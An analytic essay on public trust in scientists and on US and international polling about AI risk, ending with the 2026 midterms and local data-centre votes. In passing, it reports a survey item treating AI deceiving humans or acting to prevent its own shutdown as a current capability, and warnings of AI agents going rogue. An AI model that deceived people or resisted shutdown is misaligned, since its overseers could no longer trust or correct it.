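There is some evidence for the worry, shared by many climate scientists in the 1980s, that scientists lose credibility when they issue public warnings. Vraga and colleagues showed 808 Americans an opinion article in *USA Today* by Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist. He warned about flu, severe weather, marijuana or climate change, and proposed no solutions. Readers thought he was more conservative when he warned about marijuana and somewhat more liberal when he warned about climate change.

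They also rated him less credible. On an eight-step scale, his score was 0.56 lower for marijuana than for flu (about 0.4 standard deviations) and 0.33 lower for climate change (about 0.25 standard deviations).

But the comparison between climate change and flu changes Wilson's expertise as well as the subject. He was an expert in public health when he wrote about flu or marijuana, and in meteorology when he wrote about the weather or the climate. As a meteorologist, he lost only 0.08 by moving from severe weather to climate change, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The evidence for a penalty is therefore decent for marijuana and weak for climate change.

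The average also doesn't show that trust shifted in opposite directions among liberals and conservatives. When Wilson warned about marijuana, liberals thought he was more conservative and trusted him less for it, while conservatives trusted him more because he seemed to be on their side. A scientist's choice of subject can raise trust in one group and lower it in another, even if the scientist proposes nothing.

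Recommending a policy seems to damage a scientist's credibility less than scientists fear. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested six statements about climate change by the same fictional scientist, ranging from a report of findings to calls for specific policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Controversy matters*, a 2017 study with about 2,450 Americans, had a scientist advocate solutions to all four of Vraga's problems. Advocacy raised his credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. *Controversy matters* also describes an earlier experiment in which people thought a scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only gave information. Scientists may therefore gain less than they hope by not recommending policies, since people already suspect them of having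 one in mind.

People begin judging a scientist before the scientist says anything. In March 2020, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, had 1,005 American adults choose between pairs of imaginary scientists for a local advisory board. The profiles varied at random in race, sex, field, employer and sometimes party. Party and professional background particularly influenced people's choices. An agency's choice of spokesman for a new risk therefore sends a cue, even if the agency doesn't intend it to.

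The worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust is probably exaggerated. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two British experiments that compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which set out risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. People trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more. Yet those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power ended up more in favour of it, so an institution can gain trust while persuading people less, at least in the short term. The study is also compatible with the damage that reversals do, because giving a range of figures is different from contradicting last month's advice.

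### Outside the experiment

In a 1959 article, Hovland himself noted that people seemed to change their minds much more easily in experiments than in field studies. A third to a half of an audience might shift in an experiment, while only about 5 per cent of voters in the Erie County study had changed their political position. He observed that experimenters make sure everyone receives the message, usually choose subjects on which people don't have firm views, and ask about opinions soon afterwards.

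In 2010, Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit compared survey experiments with real announcements more directly. They ran experiments about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and about immigration, around the time the government made announcements on the same subjects. Giving people the information in a survey changed what they knew and thought, but the real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. Among people who had come across the news, the effects were smaller than in the experiments and sometimes in the opposite direction.

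An article or programme has less effect on the public when people can choose what to read or watch, partly because fewer people see it. If an article changes the minds of 20 per cent of its readers, and one person in ten reads it, it changes the minds of 2 per cent of the public. The real figure may be lower still, because the readers are not a random tenth. In experiments by Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson, partisan news programmes had less effect on the whole audience when people could switch to entertainment, as they can at home.

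When people choose their own information, it can also appear to have persuaded them even if it has not. Earlier polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, so some researchers expected support to grow as more people heard of it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the people who had looked into nanotechnology were mostly those who like new technology anyway. When Kahan's team gave information to all participants, support did not rise overall. Surveys that link people's beliefs to their favourite sources have the same problem, so the natural experiment with Hannity and Carlson is valuable despite its flaws.

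Experiments can understate the influence of sources too. They seldom repeat a message for months or show participants other people agreeing with it. They also keep the source's name attached to the claim, whereas people who pass on a warning often leave out where they heard it. People readily accept claims with no source, so a podcaster's guess about a new danger might be more convincing in the third retelling than it was from the podcaster.

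The direction of these results is therefore a better guide than their size. A survey experiment can show fairly reliably that Republicans take a climate correction more seriously from a Republican, because both groups read the same words. It can't measure how many Republicans would ever hear such a correction. Hovland and Weiss noted another limit in 1951. They had picked sources that could plausibly have argued either side, and thought that the effect of credibility might not fade in the same way when people can't think of an issue without thinking of the person who stands for it. For climate change in America that person was Al Gore, and his opponents easily remembered that the message came from him.

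## Surveys of whom different publics trust on AI risk

Experiments show little about whom people would turn to on their own. Pollsters have asked about this directly for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in the United States.

AI is a vaguer hazard than a virus or a chemical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 (Anthropic 2026). Sixty-four per cent worried about AI eliminating jobs, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone might reasonably trust an economist on jobs and a computer scientist on extinction, but most polls measure trust on "AI" or "AI safety"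 as a whole.

### Four meanings of trust

Pollsters have asked people whom they trust to give guidance on AI safety, to decide how AI develops, to regulate it, and to use it responsibly. Only the question about guidance measures whom people would believe about the danger, though news reports tend to treat the answers to all four as interchangeable. A woman might believe everything a university researcher tells her about AI and still want an elected government to decide what to do. She might trust her brother to use a chatbot sensibly without caring whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction.

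Americans rank institutions differently depending on the question. When Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI's development and use, 20 per cent chose the federal government and 15 per cent chose AI companies. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies ranked higher than the federal government. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives net scores, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who don't, of −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government.

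*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67 per cent of the 5,119 adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, while 59 per cent lacked confidence in companies. Pew asked about a different job in each case, so the lower figure for companies doesn't mean that Americans would rather have companies regulate themselves.

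### Guidance on safety

The best evidence on preferred sources of guidance on AI safety comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which commissioned it, is an interested party, a non-profit that wants strict limits on advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, shows that AI researchers at universities came first. International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also did well.

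*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) summary of its own survey, combines trust in university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies into a single figure of 69 per cent. Each group could have been trusted by well under half the public. FLI also stands to gain from the finding, since it is a non-profit that speaks about AI safety and it calls the survey a "clear mandate" for policymakers.

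University researchers' lead is still fairly believable, because it doesn't depend on whether people agree with FLI. The researchers were among the most trusted sources for the 56 per cent of Americans who thought companies should never build AI as capable as human experts, or should first confirm that people can control it. The same was true for the 17 per cent who wanted development to go ahead in the normal way or as fast as possible.

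One in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance. The share was 35 per cent among people who had never used AI, 31 per cent among Republican women, and 29 per cent among both conservatives and rural residents. These groups overlap. The pollster listed them because their figures were the highest, and choosing groups this way tends to favour those that scored high partly by chance. If the survey included about 300 Republican women, sampling error alone could move their figure by about 5 points either way.

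Thirty per cent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody, as did 26 per cent of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, so a lack of knowledge about AI is unlikely to be the only reason people distrust everyone. A retired farmer who has never opened a chatbot may not know who the candidates are, whereas an engineer who reads about AI every day may have looked into them and decided not to trust them.

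The knowledge test is also flawed because it partly measures worry. People were asked about 16 abilities, and were marked correct if they said that AI could already deceive humans or act to prevent people from shutting it down. Someone who was already alarmed would be more likely to get these right, so it is less surprising that high scorers were keener on strict rules. The low scorers, about 15 per cent of the sample, trusted company executives and engineers for guidance as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits.

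People don't usually hear from the sources they say they trust. Americans got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. A university researcher may reach them only as a quotation in a video, and the video's maker chose whom to quote. If a default authority is the one people rely on in practice, it might be the video's maker, and we can't learn this by asking people whom they trust.

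### Why AI scientists can lead the list and still rate badly

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. The data came from surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, each with 1,500 to 1,800 adults. Respondents rated each kind of scientist on 13 qualities, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

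| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating to prudence, particularly the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists did score lowest on unintended consequences, but scientists in general don't score well on it either, and the gap between the two groups was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59 points) than for unintended consequences (0.52). People seem to doubt AI scientists' honesty and values about as much as their caution, and their competence much less.

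This can be true even though university AI researchers top FLI's list, because Walter and colleagues compared AI scientists with other scientists, whereas FLI's pollster compared them with other people who talk about AI. Similarly, a driver who thinks mechanics are less honest than doctors will still ask a mechanic about the noise in her engine.

Respondents to the two surveys may also have pictured different scientists. FLI's pollster listed university researchers separately from company executives and engineers, but Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as one group. Many of the best-known people in AI work for companies, and Americans distrust AI companies, so respondents who pictured a company engineer may have rated the employer as much as the science. Researchers could test this by asking about the same 13 qualities for university and company scientists separately.

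If people do think AI scientists are knowledgeable but reckless, they should take those scientists' warnings more seriously than their reassurances, as they would with a manufacturer speaking about its own chemical. Neither survey tested this.

Americans' trust in AI scientists also differed less by politics than their trust in other scientists. In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* quotes the lead author, Dror Walter, as saying that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Choice of news media also explained little of the difference in ratings. This fits Zaller's model if party leaders haven't yet taken sides. The last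 of these surveys is from February 2025, though, and AI changes quickly, so the results may be out of date.

### Companies and their leaders

Americans' distrust of AI companies is the most consistent result in these polls. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none, while 3 per cent trusted them a lot. The poll followed warnings about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, going rogue, but one poll can't show whether those warnings lowered trust.

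Other pollsters asked somewhat different questions and got similar results. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. "Businesses" includes companies that use AI, such as a bank assessing loans, as well as those that build it. Pew's figures suggest less change. FLI's summary cites a Pew report from April 2025 in which 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in February 2026.

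Anthropic's finding that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI is harder to dismiss because it is unflattering to AI companies and one of them published it. YouGov, an established polling firm, did the fieldwork, and the sample is large enough that the national sampling error is only about 0.6 points. Anthropic might still gain from looking candid, and it used the results to draw attention to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory safety tests.

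Some Americans do trust the AI industry, though this is hard to see in the averages. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, people earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning less than $50,000 gave them −22. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day both at work and at home, about 6 per cent of Americans, were more trusting of every institution it asked about. They may have learned from experience that AI is safer than others think, or they may equally have been optimists who adopted AI early, like the people who first looked into nanotechnology.

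Being young doesn't have the same effect. Gallup found that among Americans aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Laughlin reports that Generation Z (born from about the mid-1990s) trusted leading AI brands less than any older generation did. This counts against the idea that growing up with AI will lead people to trust AI companies.

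AI brands look more popular when people judge them one at a time than when they judge AI companies as a group. In April 2026, ten leading AI brands had an average net score of +8.5 for doing "the right thing". A few days later, "AI companies" as a group scored −14 for using AI responsibly. The questions were worded differently, but people may also like a tool they use while distrusting the industry that makes it. About three-quarters of Americans didn't know of, or had no view on, brands such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, so many people who hear a warning about AI from one of these companies may know little about the company.

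### Who should decide

When FLI's pollster asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. People who scored low on the knowledge test and people who wanted development to go ahead both put companies first.

In Anthropic's survey, independent experts led with 43 per cent, more than twice the share for any other institution. International bodies got 20 per cent, the same as the federal government, although they had done well in FLI's survey. The results may differ because FLI's question about who should decide used the word "scientific", while "international bodies" might make people think of the United Nations.

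"Independent experts" is also a flattering description, and each respondent decides who fits it. One may picture a professor with no industry funding, another a former engineer who hosts a podcast. So 43 per cent of Americans could choose independent experts and still disagree about every expert who speaks. Leiss's advice to rely on credible third parties has the same problem.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between countries or one between government and business. They could also say that no oversight was necessary or answer "none of the above".

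"None of the above" was the most common single answer, even though 78 per cent of respondents had rated monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10 for importance. Sargent and colleagues take this answer to mean that respondents had no opinion. Some probably meant that, but the answer is at least as consistent with having considered every option and trusting none of them. A fifth of Americans polled for FLI said they trusted nobody for guidance, so the second reading deserves more weight than Sargent and colleagues give it.

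Among people who chose an institution, more than half preferred one of the two kinds of partnership. Those who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a partnership between countries, while those who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. The same person can hold both views, which may be one reason so many people liked none of the options.

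Millennials, born from 1980 to 1995, trusted private firms more than Generation Z did. Their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were nearly eight times as high, after allowing for income, sex and the respondents' other views. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Gallup's and Morning Consult's results.

### Friends and family

On one measure, Americans trust themselves and the people close to them more than any institution. In Morning Consult's survey, people gave themselves a net score of +16, their families +7 and their friends +5. Every institution scored below zero, from healthcare providers (−1) and schools and universities (−3) down to news organisations (−22) and the federal government.

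Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to *use* AI responsibly, so this result supports the two-step flow less than it seems to. A father may trust his daughter not to make fake videos of her classmates and still not think she knows whether AI could escape human control. He knows her, whereas he has to guess what a government department does with AI. People also tend to think well of their own conduct, which probably helps explain why they trusted themselves most.

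The two kinds of trust can differ widely. Universities scored slightly below zero for using AI responsibly, but their researchers were the most trusted source of safety guidance in FLI's survey. Families and friends could show the opposite pattern. Finding the opinion leaders on AI risk would require asking people whom they last talked to about it and whether the conversation changed their minds, as Katz and Lazarsfeld did in Decatur.

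### Differences between countries

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from the spring of 2025. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 per cent. Singapore had the highest share at 81 per cent, followed by Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, all at 70 per cent or more. The share was 32 per cent in Japan and 39 per cent in Britain.

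Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries at about the same time. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55 per cent, close to the Ipsos average, but the results for some countries were noticeably different. Stanford HAI gives Pew's figure for the United States as 44 per cent, 13 points above the Ipsos result. In India, 89 per cent trusted their country in Pew's survey, compared with 65 per cent in the Ipsos one. In Germany, at least about two-thirds did, compared with 49 per cent.

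The wording may explain some of this. Ipsos asked about people's government, while Pew asked about their country, which someone can trust while disliking whoever is in office. The United States also came last partly because of which countries Ipsos included. Ipsos didn't survey Greece, where only 22 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI in Pew's survey. Americans trust their government on AI less than people in most countries do, but these surveys don't show that they trust it least in the world.

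People may give their regulators a high trust score without having looked at what those regulators do. Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI and 14 per cent had heard nothing, according to IT-Online. Supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most countries, and Pew's chart *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests that American trust changes with the party in power.

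In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI also trusted their country more to regulate it, and in Greece the gap was 35 points. If trust in regulators partly reflects liking the product, as it seemed to with GM food, some of the Singapore government's 81 per cent may be due to the popularity of AI. Morning Consult's figures for net trust in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, fit this to some extent. They were 72.5 in India and 54.8 in Indonesia, but averaged only 9.7 across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. People in some countries may also be more willing to give pollsters positive answers about anything.

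People often trust a foreign regulator more than the governments of the countries where most leading AI companies are based. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that the race to develop AI has narrowed to the United States and China, so many people distrust the two governments with the most direct power over AI. Even Americans trusted the EU (43 per cent) about as much as their own country.

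None of these international surveys covered whom people would believe about how dangerous AI is. A Singaporean who trusts her government to write good rules may still get her idea of the risk from an American podcast.

The table lists the source that each public trusted most in these surveys. "No data" means that the pollsters didn't ask the question or didn't publish a ranking for that group. The answers come from different months and different lists of options, so the columns are not comparable.

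| Public | For guidance on AI safety | To decide on AI's development | To regulate AI | To use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | University AI researchers (Bryson Gillette) | Independent experts (Anthropic); international scientific organisations (Bryson Gillette) | Own country 44%, EU 43% (Stanford HAI) | Themselves, then family (Laughlin) |
| Americans with high AI knowledge scores | University AI researchers (Bryson Gillette) | International scientific organisations (Bryson Gillette) | No data | No data |
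| Americans with low AI knowledge scores | Tie between university researchers, non-profit researchers and company staff (Bryson Gillette) | Technology companies (Bryson Gillette) | No data | No data |
| Americans who want advanced AI to go ahead | University researchers and technology journalists (Bryson Gillette) | Technology companies (Bryson Gillette) | No data | No data |
| Americans who have never used AI | No data on the leading source; 35% trust nobody (Bryson Gillette) | No data | No data | No data |
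| Republican women | No data on the leading source; 31% trust nobody (Bryson Gillette) | No data | No data | No data |
| Americans under 30 | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Adults in 25 countries (median) | No data | No data | Own country 55%, EU 53% (Poushter and colleagues; Pew Research Center) | No data |
| Singaporeans | No data | No data | Own government 81%, with no alternatives ranked (Stanford HAI) | No data |

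## Polls and elections on which party owns AI

By the autumn of 2026, fewer than half of Americans trusted one political party more than the other to deal with AI, and they split almost evenly between the two. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center, an American polling organisation, ran from 24 to 28 September. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally.

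### Trust in the parties

Pollsters usually measure party issue ownership by asking which party would handle an issue better, and people tend to name the party they already like. But on AI, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly three in ten on each side said neither party was, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, said of politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there." She told Ortutay and Sanders she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulating AI, but she didn't expect the Democrats to do better.

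Many Americans shared her view. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more. At least 44 per cent of adults (67 − 23) therefore disapproved of Trump's handling of AI without trusting the Democrats more. The interviews ended the day before Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, so the poll doesn't measure whether the accord helped him.

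In NBC News' *Poll* from March 2026, 20 per cent of voters thought the Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 per cent thought the Democrats were. Another 33 per cent chose neither, and 24 per cent said the parties were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than either did on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped to run it, called the issue "up for grabs". The poll covered 1,000 registered voters, according to The Washington Times (2026), whereas AP-NORC interviewed all adults, so the rise in "neither" from 33 per cent in the NBC poll to 39 per cent in AP-NORC's is weak evidence that people had become more disillusioned.

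In a YouGov poll taken about a week before AP-NORC's, likely voters did trust the Democrats more than the Republicans to respond to AI (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). The Democrats were about to win a landslide, so some of these voters may have been naming the party they planned to vote for.

Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Part of what Gusfield meant by ownership is settling who must act, and a party could win a reputation for handling AI well without doing that.

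Surveys outside the United States have asked about governments more often than parties. With Labour in office, 39 per cent of people in Britain told Ipsos that they trusted their government on AI, but they didn't necessarily think Labour was the best party on the issue. Some may have trusted officials whichever party was in power, and some who distrusted the government may have thought the Conservatives would be worse.

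Such answers also depend on who is in office. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to the White House, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. For the European Union, 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats expressed the same trust.

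### Whether concern is dividing by party

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties were further apart in 2023, when the figures were about 59 per cent for Republicans and 46 per cent for Democrats. Republicans had since become less concerned and Democrats more so.

That October, a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults also found the parties close together, with nearly half of each choosing one of the two highest of five ratings for how risky AI would be for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). In 2026, YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC asked whether AI was advancing too quickly.

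| Survey | View of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 (Eom and colleagues) | One of the two highest ratings of risk to society | 49% | 47% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | Developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

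These surveys don't form one trend, although the gap seems to grow from 1 point to 22 in fifteen months. Someone can think AI is risky for society and still not want it to slow down, perhaps because she fears China would get ahead. Pew also counted independents who lean towards a party as that party's supporters, while the Wisconsin researchers reported independents separately.

The last two questions are nearly the same, yet the gap between the parties is 5 points in one survey and 22 in the other. The parties may have moved apart over the summer. By early October, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one because of China, which gave Republicans a cue about the pace of AI in particular. But the two pollsters use different panels, which could account for some of the difference. Pew's figures are better evidence of the direction of change because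 Pew repeated the same question, but its latest figures are from June 2025.

Even in AP-NORC's survey, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The 22-point partisan gap is less than half the gap Gallup found on climate change in 2017, though Gallup asked about worry.

Opinions of AI companies have divided more clearly by party. Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans may not have sided with the administration, or may not have heard of the dispute. A company's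 reputation can also depend on its executives' politics, so these gaps are only indirect evidence of how dangerous people think AI is.

The parties' supporters were closer on regulation. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Forty-eight per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats considered too little regulation the greater risk. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little about AI, with little difference between parties. Republicans in AP-NORC's survey cared more than Democrats about competing with China, but someone can want to beat China and still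 want rules for American companies.

### AI money in the midterms

In November 2026, halfway through Trump's term, Americans gave the Democrats their largest majority in Congress in half a century (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026, *The Receipts*). It was also the first general election in which groups focused on AI spent heavily, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses another tracker, puts it at $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger safeguards.

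The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants binding safety rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm.

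Voters probably learned little from this spending about which party was better on AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject. The networks wanted to elect sympathetic politicians and may have thought other subjects would win more votes.

Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not mean that voters had rejected the cause.

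In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, which would probably have happened in a Democratic landslide whatever the candidates thought about AI.

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, did attack candidates over AI. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets in the general election lost, but that total counts Jon Husted twice, because the Republican senator from Ohio was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the groups' influence from the landslide, in which Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

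Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar argument from members' records. Newsweek had rated everyone in Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (in favour of speeding it up), and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were on the favourable side. But this would be weak evidence if most of the Republicans who kept their seats were on the favourable side too.

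### Votes on data centres

Voters encountered AI most directly through data centres, the large buildings that house its computers. Local ballots included 41 measures about data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

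Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the places that passed restrictions. The exit polls support his view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Earlier in the year, opposition had been more partisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from February and March, 57 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area, while 34 per cent of Republicans were neutral. Many of those neutral Republicans may have made up their minds during the campaign, although the two polls covered different groups of people.

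If so, they didn't learn it from their party's members of Congress. On Newsweek's scale, congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Under Zaller's model, Republican voters should have warmed to data centres, at least if they followed politics closely. Instead, some Republican politicians moved towards the voters. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but still lost. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

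As at Love Canal, the hazard was local, and people did not need a national politician to point it out. Residents could see the data centre and their electricity bills, even if they couldn't tell how much it had raised them. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some worried about surveillance. When participants learned that data centres help run Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked well enough.

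The Democrats gained from this, although how much is uncertain. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll by Hart Research in which voters in battleground districts preferred the Democrats on data centres by 21 points. Neither party had led in August. Democrats accounted for $234 million of the $311 million that campaigns and other groups spent on advertisements mentioning data centres. The figures come from Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group that was urging Democrats to pursue the issue. Voters who had just helped to elect Democrats may also have rated them well on almost any issue.

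### How much AI mattered to voters

In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet in Buchanan's post-election poll, AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent. NBC News had found in October that 3 per cent of voters considered data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

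The results are compatible because the exit poll let people give several reasons. A voter in Ohio might say that corruption, grocery prices, the war with Iran and a nearby data centre were all major factors. If a pollster lets her choose only one, she may well say prices. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out that voters in the exit poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the war more often than AI. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 3,000 midterm voters, the cost of living was again the top motive, and AI was not among the other motives they highlighted.

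Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had less to campaign against. Democrats may also have run these advertisements more often in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

The 56 per cent is a poor measure of fear about AI itself, because the question combined AI with data centres. Someone angry about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of a machine.

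### Which parts of the issue are still open

In late 2026, AI as a whole could still fairly be called an issue that neither party owned, but this was less true of data centres. Neither party has much of a record on AI, so under Petrocik's theory voters will judge each part of it by an older issue it resembles.

As an issue, data centres resemble the cost of living and the environment, and the Democrats led on them by November. That lead may not last, because most Republican voters also oppose local data centres. A Republican candidate who opposes them too can erase much of it, unless voters remember who first spent $234 million on the subject.

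Democrats worry more than Republicans about losing work to AI, but neither party clearly owns the issue. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 37 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans, including people who don't work, worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Among those who work, about half of Democrats and three in ten Republicans did. The Democrats could use this worry, but Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said after the election that he didn't think the party had "a robust policy response" yet. Without one, Democrats may talk about AI and jobs but not be trusted by voters to protect those jobs.

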